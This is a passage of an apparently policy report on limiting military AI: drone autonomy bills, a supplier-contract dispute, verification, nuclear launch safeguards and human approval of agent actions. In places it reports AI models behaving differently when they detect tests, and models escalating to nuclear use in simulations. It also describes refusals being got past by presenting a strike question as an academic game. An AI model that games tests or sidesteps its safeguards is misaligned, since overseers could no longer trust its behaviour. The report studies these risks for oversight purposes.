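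Now suppose the operator marks no truck and tells the drone to find and hit any military truck within two kilometres if it loses the link. The drone is then an autonomous weapon. The directive allows it after senior review, and Gillibrand's bill forbids it without an act of Congress. Whether Slotkin's bill allows it depends on what "appropriate" means. Schiff's bill seems to forbid it, but the clause on lost links refers to "general classes" of targets that an operator has not selected. The Pentagon could argue that the operator had selected a class, military trucks. The clause should require the operator to have selected a particular truck or group of trucks.

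### Limits in supplier contracts

Companies that sell AI to militaries can also set limits on its use as a condition of sale. When Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a 2025 contract worth up to $200 million, it ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, and talks broke down in February 2026.

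Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to operate weapons without a person, and that the law had not kept up with what AI could do with data about Americans. It offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it decides how to fight within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, and didn't want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to The Independent.

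Parnell's statement does not rule out some weapons that Anthropic's terms would have excluded, because a human is involved even if a commander only switches on an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon can also change its own policy without Anthropic's agreement, which it would have needed to change the contract.

President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop defence contractors from using a firm's products in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, claiming the government was punishing it for its views. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the company's challenge. These early rulings concerned whether the government could penalise Anthropic in this way,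 not whether the Pentagon has to accept a supplier's conditions. The Pentagon can generally buy from another supplier.

It did so almost at once. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had kept similar limits, partly by technical means, since its models would run only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. A drone that has lost its link can't use a model in a data centre, so this restricts the kind of autonomy that jamming encourages. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to drones whose links worked.

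Contracts are a weak limit on their own. A supplier may not be able to see how an army uses its model on a classified network, and it risks losing the business if it objects. Trump's June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to revise its buying procedures so that it can quickly adopt advanced models from several companies, which reduces the influence of any one of them. An army can use an open-weight model without a supplier's permission.

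Another objection to setting limits by contract is that voters can't remove a company's management, as they can a government whose weapons policy they dislike. But if Congress hasn't passed a law, a contract may be the only limit that the Pentagon can't change by itself.

Congress could also use contracts to get information from suppliers. Gillibrand's bill would require suppliers of the most advanced models to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised actions, within seven days. Suppliers would have to report only what they know about their own product, not judge whether a strike was right.

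### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted binding rules, but Russia and the United States objected. The conference settled on the wording "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

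This goes a little further than the previous mandate, under which experts were to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". But an instrument can be a political declaration that binds nobody, and the consensus rule lets any country block the result, including the two that objected. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The United States has preferred national policies, such as Directive 3000.09, and voluntary commitments.

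The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other groups of countries did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty, although both came under pressure over their use of the weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start the same way, without several of the countries that make the most drones. It might also lose members when they felt threatened. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states began to leave the mine treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

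Countries that fear each other also want to know whether the other side is complying, which is unusually hard to verify for autonomous weapons.

### Checking whether autonomy is switched on

Someone watching a drone attack a truck could not tell whether the operator or the software had picked the target. The drone would have the same camera, processor and explosive in either case. A missing radio signal proves little, because a human-operated drone can also lose its link.

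An inspector could learn more by examining the drone directly, but a soldier can load different software in minutes, so the inspection would reveal little about how the drone will operate in a later attack. Armies will also resist showing their code to a rival, who could use it to find ways of fooling the weapon. Nuclear arms treaties have relied on counting large objects such as missiles and bombers, but a limit on software settings gives inspectors no such objects to count.

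#### Logs

A good log would record what the operator saw and selected, when the link failed and when the warhead armed. The operator's station could sign each entry and include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that anyone checking the log would notice a missing entry. An inspector could then compare the number of drones that hit something with the number of selections logged. If 500 drones hit something and the logs contain 450 selections, the army would have to explain the other 50 attacks.

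An attack drone usually destroys its own log. The operator's station keeps a record only until the link fails, so the last 27 seconds, when the software might have switched trucks, are missing. A signature also can't prove that an entry was honest. An operator could mark an empty field to create a valid selection, then let the software find a target.

#### Tests

Inspectors could choose drones at random from an army's stores, cut their communication links in flight and see whether they attacked decoys that nobody had selected as targets. This would test what the weapon does without revealing its code. A drone that attacked a decoy would fail, but a pass would show only how that software behaved that day.

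Software can also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An army could design its software to do the same, and some AI models already behave differently when they seem to detect a test. Surprise tests in realistic conditions would make cheating harder. The HALO Act would add quarterly cyber tests, which might also reveal changes to the software since the last test.

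#### Hardware limits

A physical limit would be easier to inspect. The warhead could have a circuit, separate from the AI, that arms it only after receiving a signed code from the operator's station and disarms it 60 seconds later. At 30 metres a second, the drone could travel at most 1.8 kilometres in that time. The operator could still hit the truck after losing the link, but the drone couldn't spend an hour searching for something to attack. As with a data diode, an inspector could test the circuit without understanding the AI.

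The circuit wouldn't stop the drone from hitting the wrong truck within the minute, and a workshop could remove the circuit. Seals and tamper-resistant parts, which the HALO Act would require in some form, would make removal easier to detect on drones still in storage. They would do little about drones that units build near the front from commercial parts, as many in Ukraine have done.

These checks work much better when a government inspects its own forces than when rivals inspect each other. A national test office can demand the code, keep it secret and repeat inspections without warning. A country that exports drones could fit the arming circuit before delivery and make it a condition of future sales and spare parts. During a war, outsiders will probably get nothing more than wreckage. The software on a recovered drone may show what the drone could have done, but not who chose the target.

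## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is the narrowest limit on connecting AI to weapons, and the one governments most often say they support. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces built part of this limit into their equipment decades ago, to stop people rather than software.

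### The older safeguards

Under two-person control, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a US missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon won't arm without the code, and on some types repeated wrong guesses disable it. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, partly because it kept bombs at allies' bases in Europe and wanted to be sure nobody there could use one without the president's permission.

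Authentication codes protect launch orders against forgery. The president proves his identity with a code from a card. Launch crews compare the order they receive with sealed codes from a safe and launch only if the codes match.

These safeguards work against software as well as people. A code lock stops any person or program that lacks the code, and software can't turn a physical key unless someone has connected a motor to it. A legislature could therefore start by forbidding the armed forces to replace hand-operated steps with software when they modernise their launch systems. A law that only reserves the decision for the president offers less protection than a lock because it can't stop a crew that disobeys it.

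How well equipment works still depends on how people use it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros, so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Two-person control also doesn't cover the decision to launch. The US president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and the crews check only that the order is genuine. An order based on a false warning would still be genuine, so the safeguards would not stop it.

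### The 2023 bill and the policy that followed

In May 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, without "meaningful human control". The bill defines this as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

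The House version had five Republican and 20 Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. The campaign group Council for a Livable World said in *‘A Timely and Appropriate Response to Modern Nuclear Weapons Concerns’* (2023) that the bill would codify existing Pentagon policy. But both versions went to committee and lapsed when that Congress ended.

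The bill would have been a weak limit because it banned spending money to use such a weapon, but not to build or install one. Nobody would have broken the law until the launch, when a spending ban is of little use. A ban on connecting autonomous systems to launch controls would be better, because an inspector could find a breach in peacetime. The bill's clause on targets was also narrower than it seems, because it applied only to weapons that can both select and engage targets. It would not have covered a program that drew up a target list for officers.

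One strength of the ban is that it covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI. The Soviet Union developed a "dead hand", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes as a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons. Most accounts say that a few officers in a bunker still had to give the final command. Without them, the system could have launched missiles by following fixed rules, so a ban that used the EU's definition of AI would not have covered it.

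Congress settled for a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, quotes in a speech (Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Under the policy, AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision takes "positive human actions". This wording concerns how the military carries out a decision and leaves open how the president reaches it.

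The executive branch has promised more. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said a person would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and the United States repeated the promise in 2026. A president can drop it without asking Congress. The military AI bills of 2026 deal mainly with conventional weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence act is also worth checking for the current law.

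### What the United States and China have written down

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kimball notes that both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement isn't a treaty and provides no way to check compliance.

The talks between Trump and Xi in November 2026 are less well documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the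 talks contained this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

China's written account of the leaders' September meeting used a more general phrase, saying AI should be "always under human control", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. That wording is broad enough to cover chatbots as well as nuclear launch systems.

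On nuclear weapons, the 2024 sentence still seems to be the firmer commitment. Bessent's version covers a nuclear launch, which is a major military action, but a person can be "involved" without being in control. His version is also only a spoken summary, so neither government would have a text to cite if the other broke the commitment.

### The votes at the United Nations

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure this.

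The resolution passed its committee stage in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

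Four of the six nuclear-armed states that voted against the resolution had made similar promises. They may have objected to its coverage of parts of the command system where armed forces are already installing AI, or to its request that they tell others about their safeguards. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained and cited the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

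The texts differ most on whether they cover AI that informs the decision.

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover AI in warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, if the military considers the action critical |
| Senate bill, 2023 | Targets, and the time, location and manner of use | Only inside an autonomous weapon |
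| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | Execution of the president's decisions | Not in the phrase that Kimball quotes |
| UN resolution, 2025 | The whole command system | Yes, but the resolution doesn't bind anyone |

### A decision made in minutes

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take half that or less. The military needs some of that time to detect the launch, confirm it, reach the president and send out his order, which may leave him less than ten minutes to decide. He can't study the sensor data himself, so he relies on officers and their software for information about the attack and his options.

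The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, including analyzing large amounts of data. Kimball expects that leaders could one day receive a list of responses devised by algorithms. A president who picked from that list would be making a human decision, but much of it would already have been made when the list was written.

Kimball also warns about the Pentagon's plans to combine nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy that hacked the conventional part could appear to be attacking the nuclear forces, even if it had no such intention.

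#### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

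The computers in Petrov's bunker couldn't launch anything, so the Soviet Union would have complied with a ban on launches by machine that night, whatever he had reported. It helped that he could compare two separate sources and had reasons to doubt one of them. If AI had merged the satellite and radar data into a single figure, such as a 95% chance of attack, he would have had much less information to judge by. A legislature could require warning systems to show officers the data from each sensor, and forbid software from classifying an event as an attack based on only one kind of sensor.

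#### Better warning can also prevent errors

Better software might not have raised the alarm. A program trained on years of satellite images could learn to recognize sunlight on clouds. The United States has had false alarms too, including one in 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and others in 1980 from a faulty computer chip. A program that compared each alert with every other sensor might find such faults within seconds, giving leaders more time to think. A ban on all AI in early warning would rule out these improvements.

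Nobody can train a program on real nuclear missile attacks, because there haven't been any. Officers may also trust a better system too much. Suppose an old system gives one false alarm a year and officers recognise 99 out of 100 of them. A new system gives one every ten years, but officers have come to rely on it and recognise only nine out of ten. With either system, they mistake a false alarm for a real attack about once a century. The figures are invented, but they show how extra trust can cancel out the benefit of better software.

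The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* suggests letting AI systems restrain human escalation but never start or increase it. This rule could keep most of the benefit. Early-warning software, for example, could question an alarm but not confirm one. The danger is that it might cast doubt on a real attack. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after such an error, but it couldn't take back a mistaken launch. A country whose missiles all sit in known silos would be less willing to accept this rule.

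### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

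Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and a real launch decision has a very short deadline.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule simulating accidents escalated it to all-out war. The LessWrong post objects that these accidents happened 46 times and could only escalate, by one to three steps. It also argues that the game rewarded aggression. Payne himself says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

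Jensen and colleagues, at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much more restraint. They asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that could escalate. They varied the country and the wording and gave each model every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

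The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear use, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the study design, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns.

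A model's inconsistency matters more than these averages to anyone who might use it as an adviser. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a president who asked twice could get opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect the countries' actual policies. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether human advisers would be more consistent.

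In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues had nine models decide whether to launch a nuclear strike against a fictional country that couldn't retaliate. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A limit therefore shouldn't rely on developers training their models to refuse.

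Simulations may still be useful in peacetime. Keay, in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, argues that they could help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control. Leaders don't have to act on the results of an exercise within ten minutes, so a law could allow AI in exercises but forbid it to recommend nuclear responses during a crisis.

Kimball wants governments to keep AI used in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. The first rule is much easier to enforce because inspectors can check for a physical connection. The second requires defining what counts as choosing a target, since AI may already have sorted the intelligence that a human planner uses to pick targets.

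### Whether one state could verify another's promise

If the United States and China signed a treaty to keep AI off their launch controls, neither would want the other's inspectors in its command bunkers, because what the inspectors learned could help their country disable the system in a first strike. Even a country that let inspectors in could show them one launch console and keep another elsewhere.

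However, this promise needs less verification than most arms control. A state that keeps software from launching its missiles is safer even if its rival cheats, because a mistaken launch would invite retaliation. Cheating is a bigger problem when states agree to give up missiles, since the one that complies becomes weaker.

The incentive to cheat is stronger for a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders, which is why the Soviet Union wanted a "dead hand" system that could retaliate after their deaths. Some governments may also want rivals to believe that retaliation is automatic. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A state could hide its automation while promising human control, or exaggerate it to frighten an enemy.

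States could still give each other partial evidence. Kimball proposes that each state regularly report to an international group of experts how it uses AI in nuclear command and what safeguards it has. Two rivals could also show each other a working copy of a launch console, with its hand-operated switches, away from any real base. This wouldn't prove the real consoles were the same, but it would give each side something specific to ask about. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the channel works during a crisis, one side could use it to tell the other about a software fault before anyone mistook the fault for an attack.

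Each country can inspect its own launch system far more thoroughly than another country's. A legislature could have inspectors with security clearance trace the connections between warning computers and launch controls every year and after each upgrade. They could also check how long the system gives the president to decide, though they couldn't check his judgment. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders time to question a warning from any source. Military planners would object that an enemy could destroy the missiles in silos while the president waited. For a country that also has submarines at sea, that risk seems easier to accept than the risk of launching over a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds.

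## Making human approval effective

Most proposed limits on payments and weapons let an AI system act once a person approves. If that person approves everything the system proposes, it can do whatever it could have done without them.

A person who is supposed to stop bad requests needs:

- time to check the request as well as read it
- information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the plumber's original bill
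- enough competence to recognise a mistake
- authority to refuse, so that nothing happens if the person says no or doesn't answer
- no penalty for refusing, such as a bonus that depends on how many payments the person clears

A legislature can write the last two into law fairly easily. The first three are harder to guarantee, and most experiments on approval have tested those.

### Automation bias

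Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion more readily than its accuracy justifies. People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it came from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got a recommendation from a "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

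Participants changed 23% of their answers. After advice from AI, people with the least background in AI changed an estimated 20% of their answers, those with a moderate amount 25% and those with the most 16%. A short course on AI could therefore make approvers more trusting before it made them more careful. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants had got only about half of the two-choice practice questions right, so many were probably guessing and had little reason to prefer their own judgment.

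Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Many of those trials involved correct advice; when the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets had done better during practice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

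Military training may explain the difference, although cadets also differ from civilians in other ways. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, but judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include cases where participants had already given the right answer.

Rejecting a machine's advice can be as deadly as accepting it. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

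### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the system had mistaken both of the planes it shot down for enemy missiles.

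Real missiles were rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriots might have had to counter, compared with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of all its alarms would be false. An operator who has learned to trust the system and has only seconds to decide would struggle to identify the false alarms.

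Researchers disagree about how much to blame the operators. A 2017 CNAS report by the Army psychologist John Hawley describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Brookings says automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado shooting. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines earlier causes in how the military buys and develops software. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that an Army team recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they need.

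The Army's habits mattered as well as its equipment. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. A law that requires an operator should therefore also cover how the operator trains and what the system does by default.

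### What people approve when an agent asks

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when asked to approve the whole job.

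Anthropic tested how closely people check approval requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through, they were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a customer whose agent is spending her money. Anthropic also published the figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests. That check stopped 89% of the same commands.

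People seem to do better when the requests are fewer and in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven, or 32% if we exclude one of the mild ones, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, more than a third of these participants let the agent read their bank transactions.

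Better information helps people reject unsafe requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file to a company's auditor. The request looks harmless unless the approver knows that the file contains invoice details the user had said not to share. In the paper's study of 80 volunteers, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, while people who saw the user's instructions, the file's history and the combined effect of the agent's actions approved 24%. With this added information, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people refused 14% of safe requests instead of 8%.

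But a clearer display can make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that helped 12 participants find an agent's errors faster. It didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Approvers also need to be skilled at the specific task they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to check an AI agent's code, some of which contained defects that the automatic tests did not catch. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a bank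 would learn little by asking its approvers how sure they were.

Approvers may also lose the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who rely on automation get less practice at the judgments that oversight requires. It recommends that employers rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and keep them doing some of the work themselves. These measures take staff time that the agent was supposed to save.

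Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes across the whole field. People may be more careful when their own money is at stake, but they may be less careful than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers if unsafe requests are rarer in practice than in that study, where they made up half of all requests.

### The case against relying on approval

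*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let its supplier shift the blame to a junior employee.

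Green would still let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

His survey predates today's AI agents, but the newer experiments mostly support him and show that results depend heavily on how an organisation arranges approval. A legislature could adopt his burden of proof and let a bank or army count human approval as a safeguard only after showing that its approvers catch bad requests. Public review would be harder for weapons, where a committee with security clearance might have to do the review instead.

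### An illustration: 10,000 payments a day

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 payments a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers spend 30 seconds on each payment and miss 40% of the harmful ones, about the rate at which Yan's participants let through unwanted actions. The reviews take about 83 hours a day, enough work for 12 people working seven hours each. Four of the ten harmful payments still go through, and nearly nine would if the reviewers did only as well as Anthropic's testers.

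Each reviewer would see 840 payments a day, of which, on average, less than one would be harmful. People find it hard to stay alert for something that rare. If the reviewers refused 14% of safe payments, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, together they would also hold up about 1,400 safe payments a day.

The company could instead review only the 2% of payments with the highest stakes, for five minutes each, which would take about 17 hours. Suppose that five of the harmful payments are for £10,000 each and fall within that 2%, and the other five are for £100 each and fall outside it. Suppose also that the longer review misses only 10% of the harmful payments it covers.

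| | All payments, 30 seconds each | Top 2%, five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 83 hours | 17 hours |
| Harmful payments that go through, on average | 4 | 5.5 |
| Money lost per day, on average | £20,200 | £5,500 |

With the shorter list, the company lets through more harmful payments but loses much less money. It misses every small error, and it misses a large theft split into small payments unless it adds up what each recipient gets. If it ranks payments by amount alone, it may also miss a modest payment to an account number that the agent has changed.

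### Improving approval and what it costs

Requiring human review only for riskier actions saves time, but someone has to decide which actions count as risky, and a dishonest user can learn to stay below the threshold. Selective review may still be safer than reviewing everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each extra request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe.

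Planting test cases would show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. If the company added 20 fake harmful payments a day, reviewing them would take ten minutes in total. After 20 working days it would have 400 results, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about five percentage points. Its software would have to block the fakes even when a reviewer approved them. An army should plant false targets only in exercises, because a mistake with a live weapon could kill someone.

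A regulator could set a pass mark, such as refusing 90% of the planted cases. Hossain and colleagues' best-informed group refused only 76% of unsafe requests, so companies would probably have to give reviewers more than half a minute per request to reach that mark. Tests might also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that a yearly test would do little to keep reviewers alert.

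A second approver doubles the review time, to about 167 hours a day if both review everything. If each misses 40% of harmful payments and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% get past both, or fewer than two a day. But two people who look at the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake. A military investigation found that operators at two Patriot batteries contributed to the shooting of the Navy jet, according to a press summary in the AI Incident Database. Two-person control of nuclear weapons guards against one person acting alone, which is a different problem. To catch errors, the second approver needs a separate source of information, such as a phone call to the supplier on a number the agent didn't provide.

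The second approver could also be software. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped just under 90%, barely more than the check alone. This is a good argument for automated checks, but a developer shouldn't be the only one to test a check on its own model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

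Holding payments to new recipients overnight would let a different person correct a bad approval, though some suppliers would get their money late. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission requests make clear whether the user can undo the action. Approvers could then focus on the actions they can't undo.

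Refusal rates are easy to measure but also easy to misread, since even a perfect reviewer in the illustration would refuse only 0.1% of payments. A minimum refusal rate would push reviewers to reject good payments to meet it. The rate is more useful for comparisons. If one team refuses far fewer planted cases than another, or if refusals stop whenever the office is busy, a supervisor should find out whether the reviewers lack time or fear the consequences of refusing. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A bank shouldn't raise an agent's cap just because the customer has approved a hundred requests.

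### When there is no time to ask

Traders and air defence crews can object that they have no time to ask anyone for approval. Knight Capital's faulty software made about 1,500 trades a second in 2012, and a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to fire.

In these cases people have to set the limits in advance, as brokers do with pre-trade limits on orders. Whoever sets a limit needs what any other approver needs, but is much more likely to have it. A risk manager can spend a week deciding how much a program may lose, ask a colleague to challenge the figure, and test whether the program stops when it reaches that limit.

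A limit set in advance must determine whether an action is allowed, not leave the decision for later. Yan asked some participants to write standing rules for their agent, using "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the user's request, a higher share than participants who had set no rules. If a trading program has to ask a person what to do when it reaches a limit, it should stop until the person answers.

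For missile defence, the right limit on automatic fire depends on what else is in the sky. After the 2003 shootings, commanders barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. That made sense when friendly flights outnumbered missile attacks by more than 4,000 to one. The crew of a ship facing a large missile attack over empty sea has good reason to allow automatic fire. A rule could allow it only in an area that a commander has declared clear of friendly and civilian aircraft, and only for an hour at a time. A plane that strayed into the area would still be in danger, and a missile could arrive just after the hour ran out.

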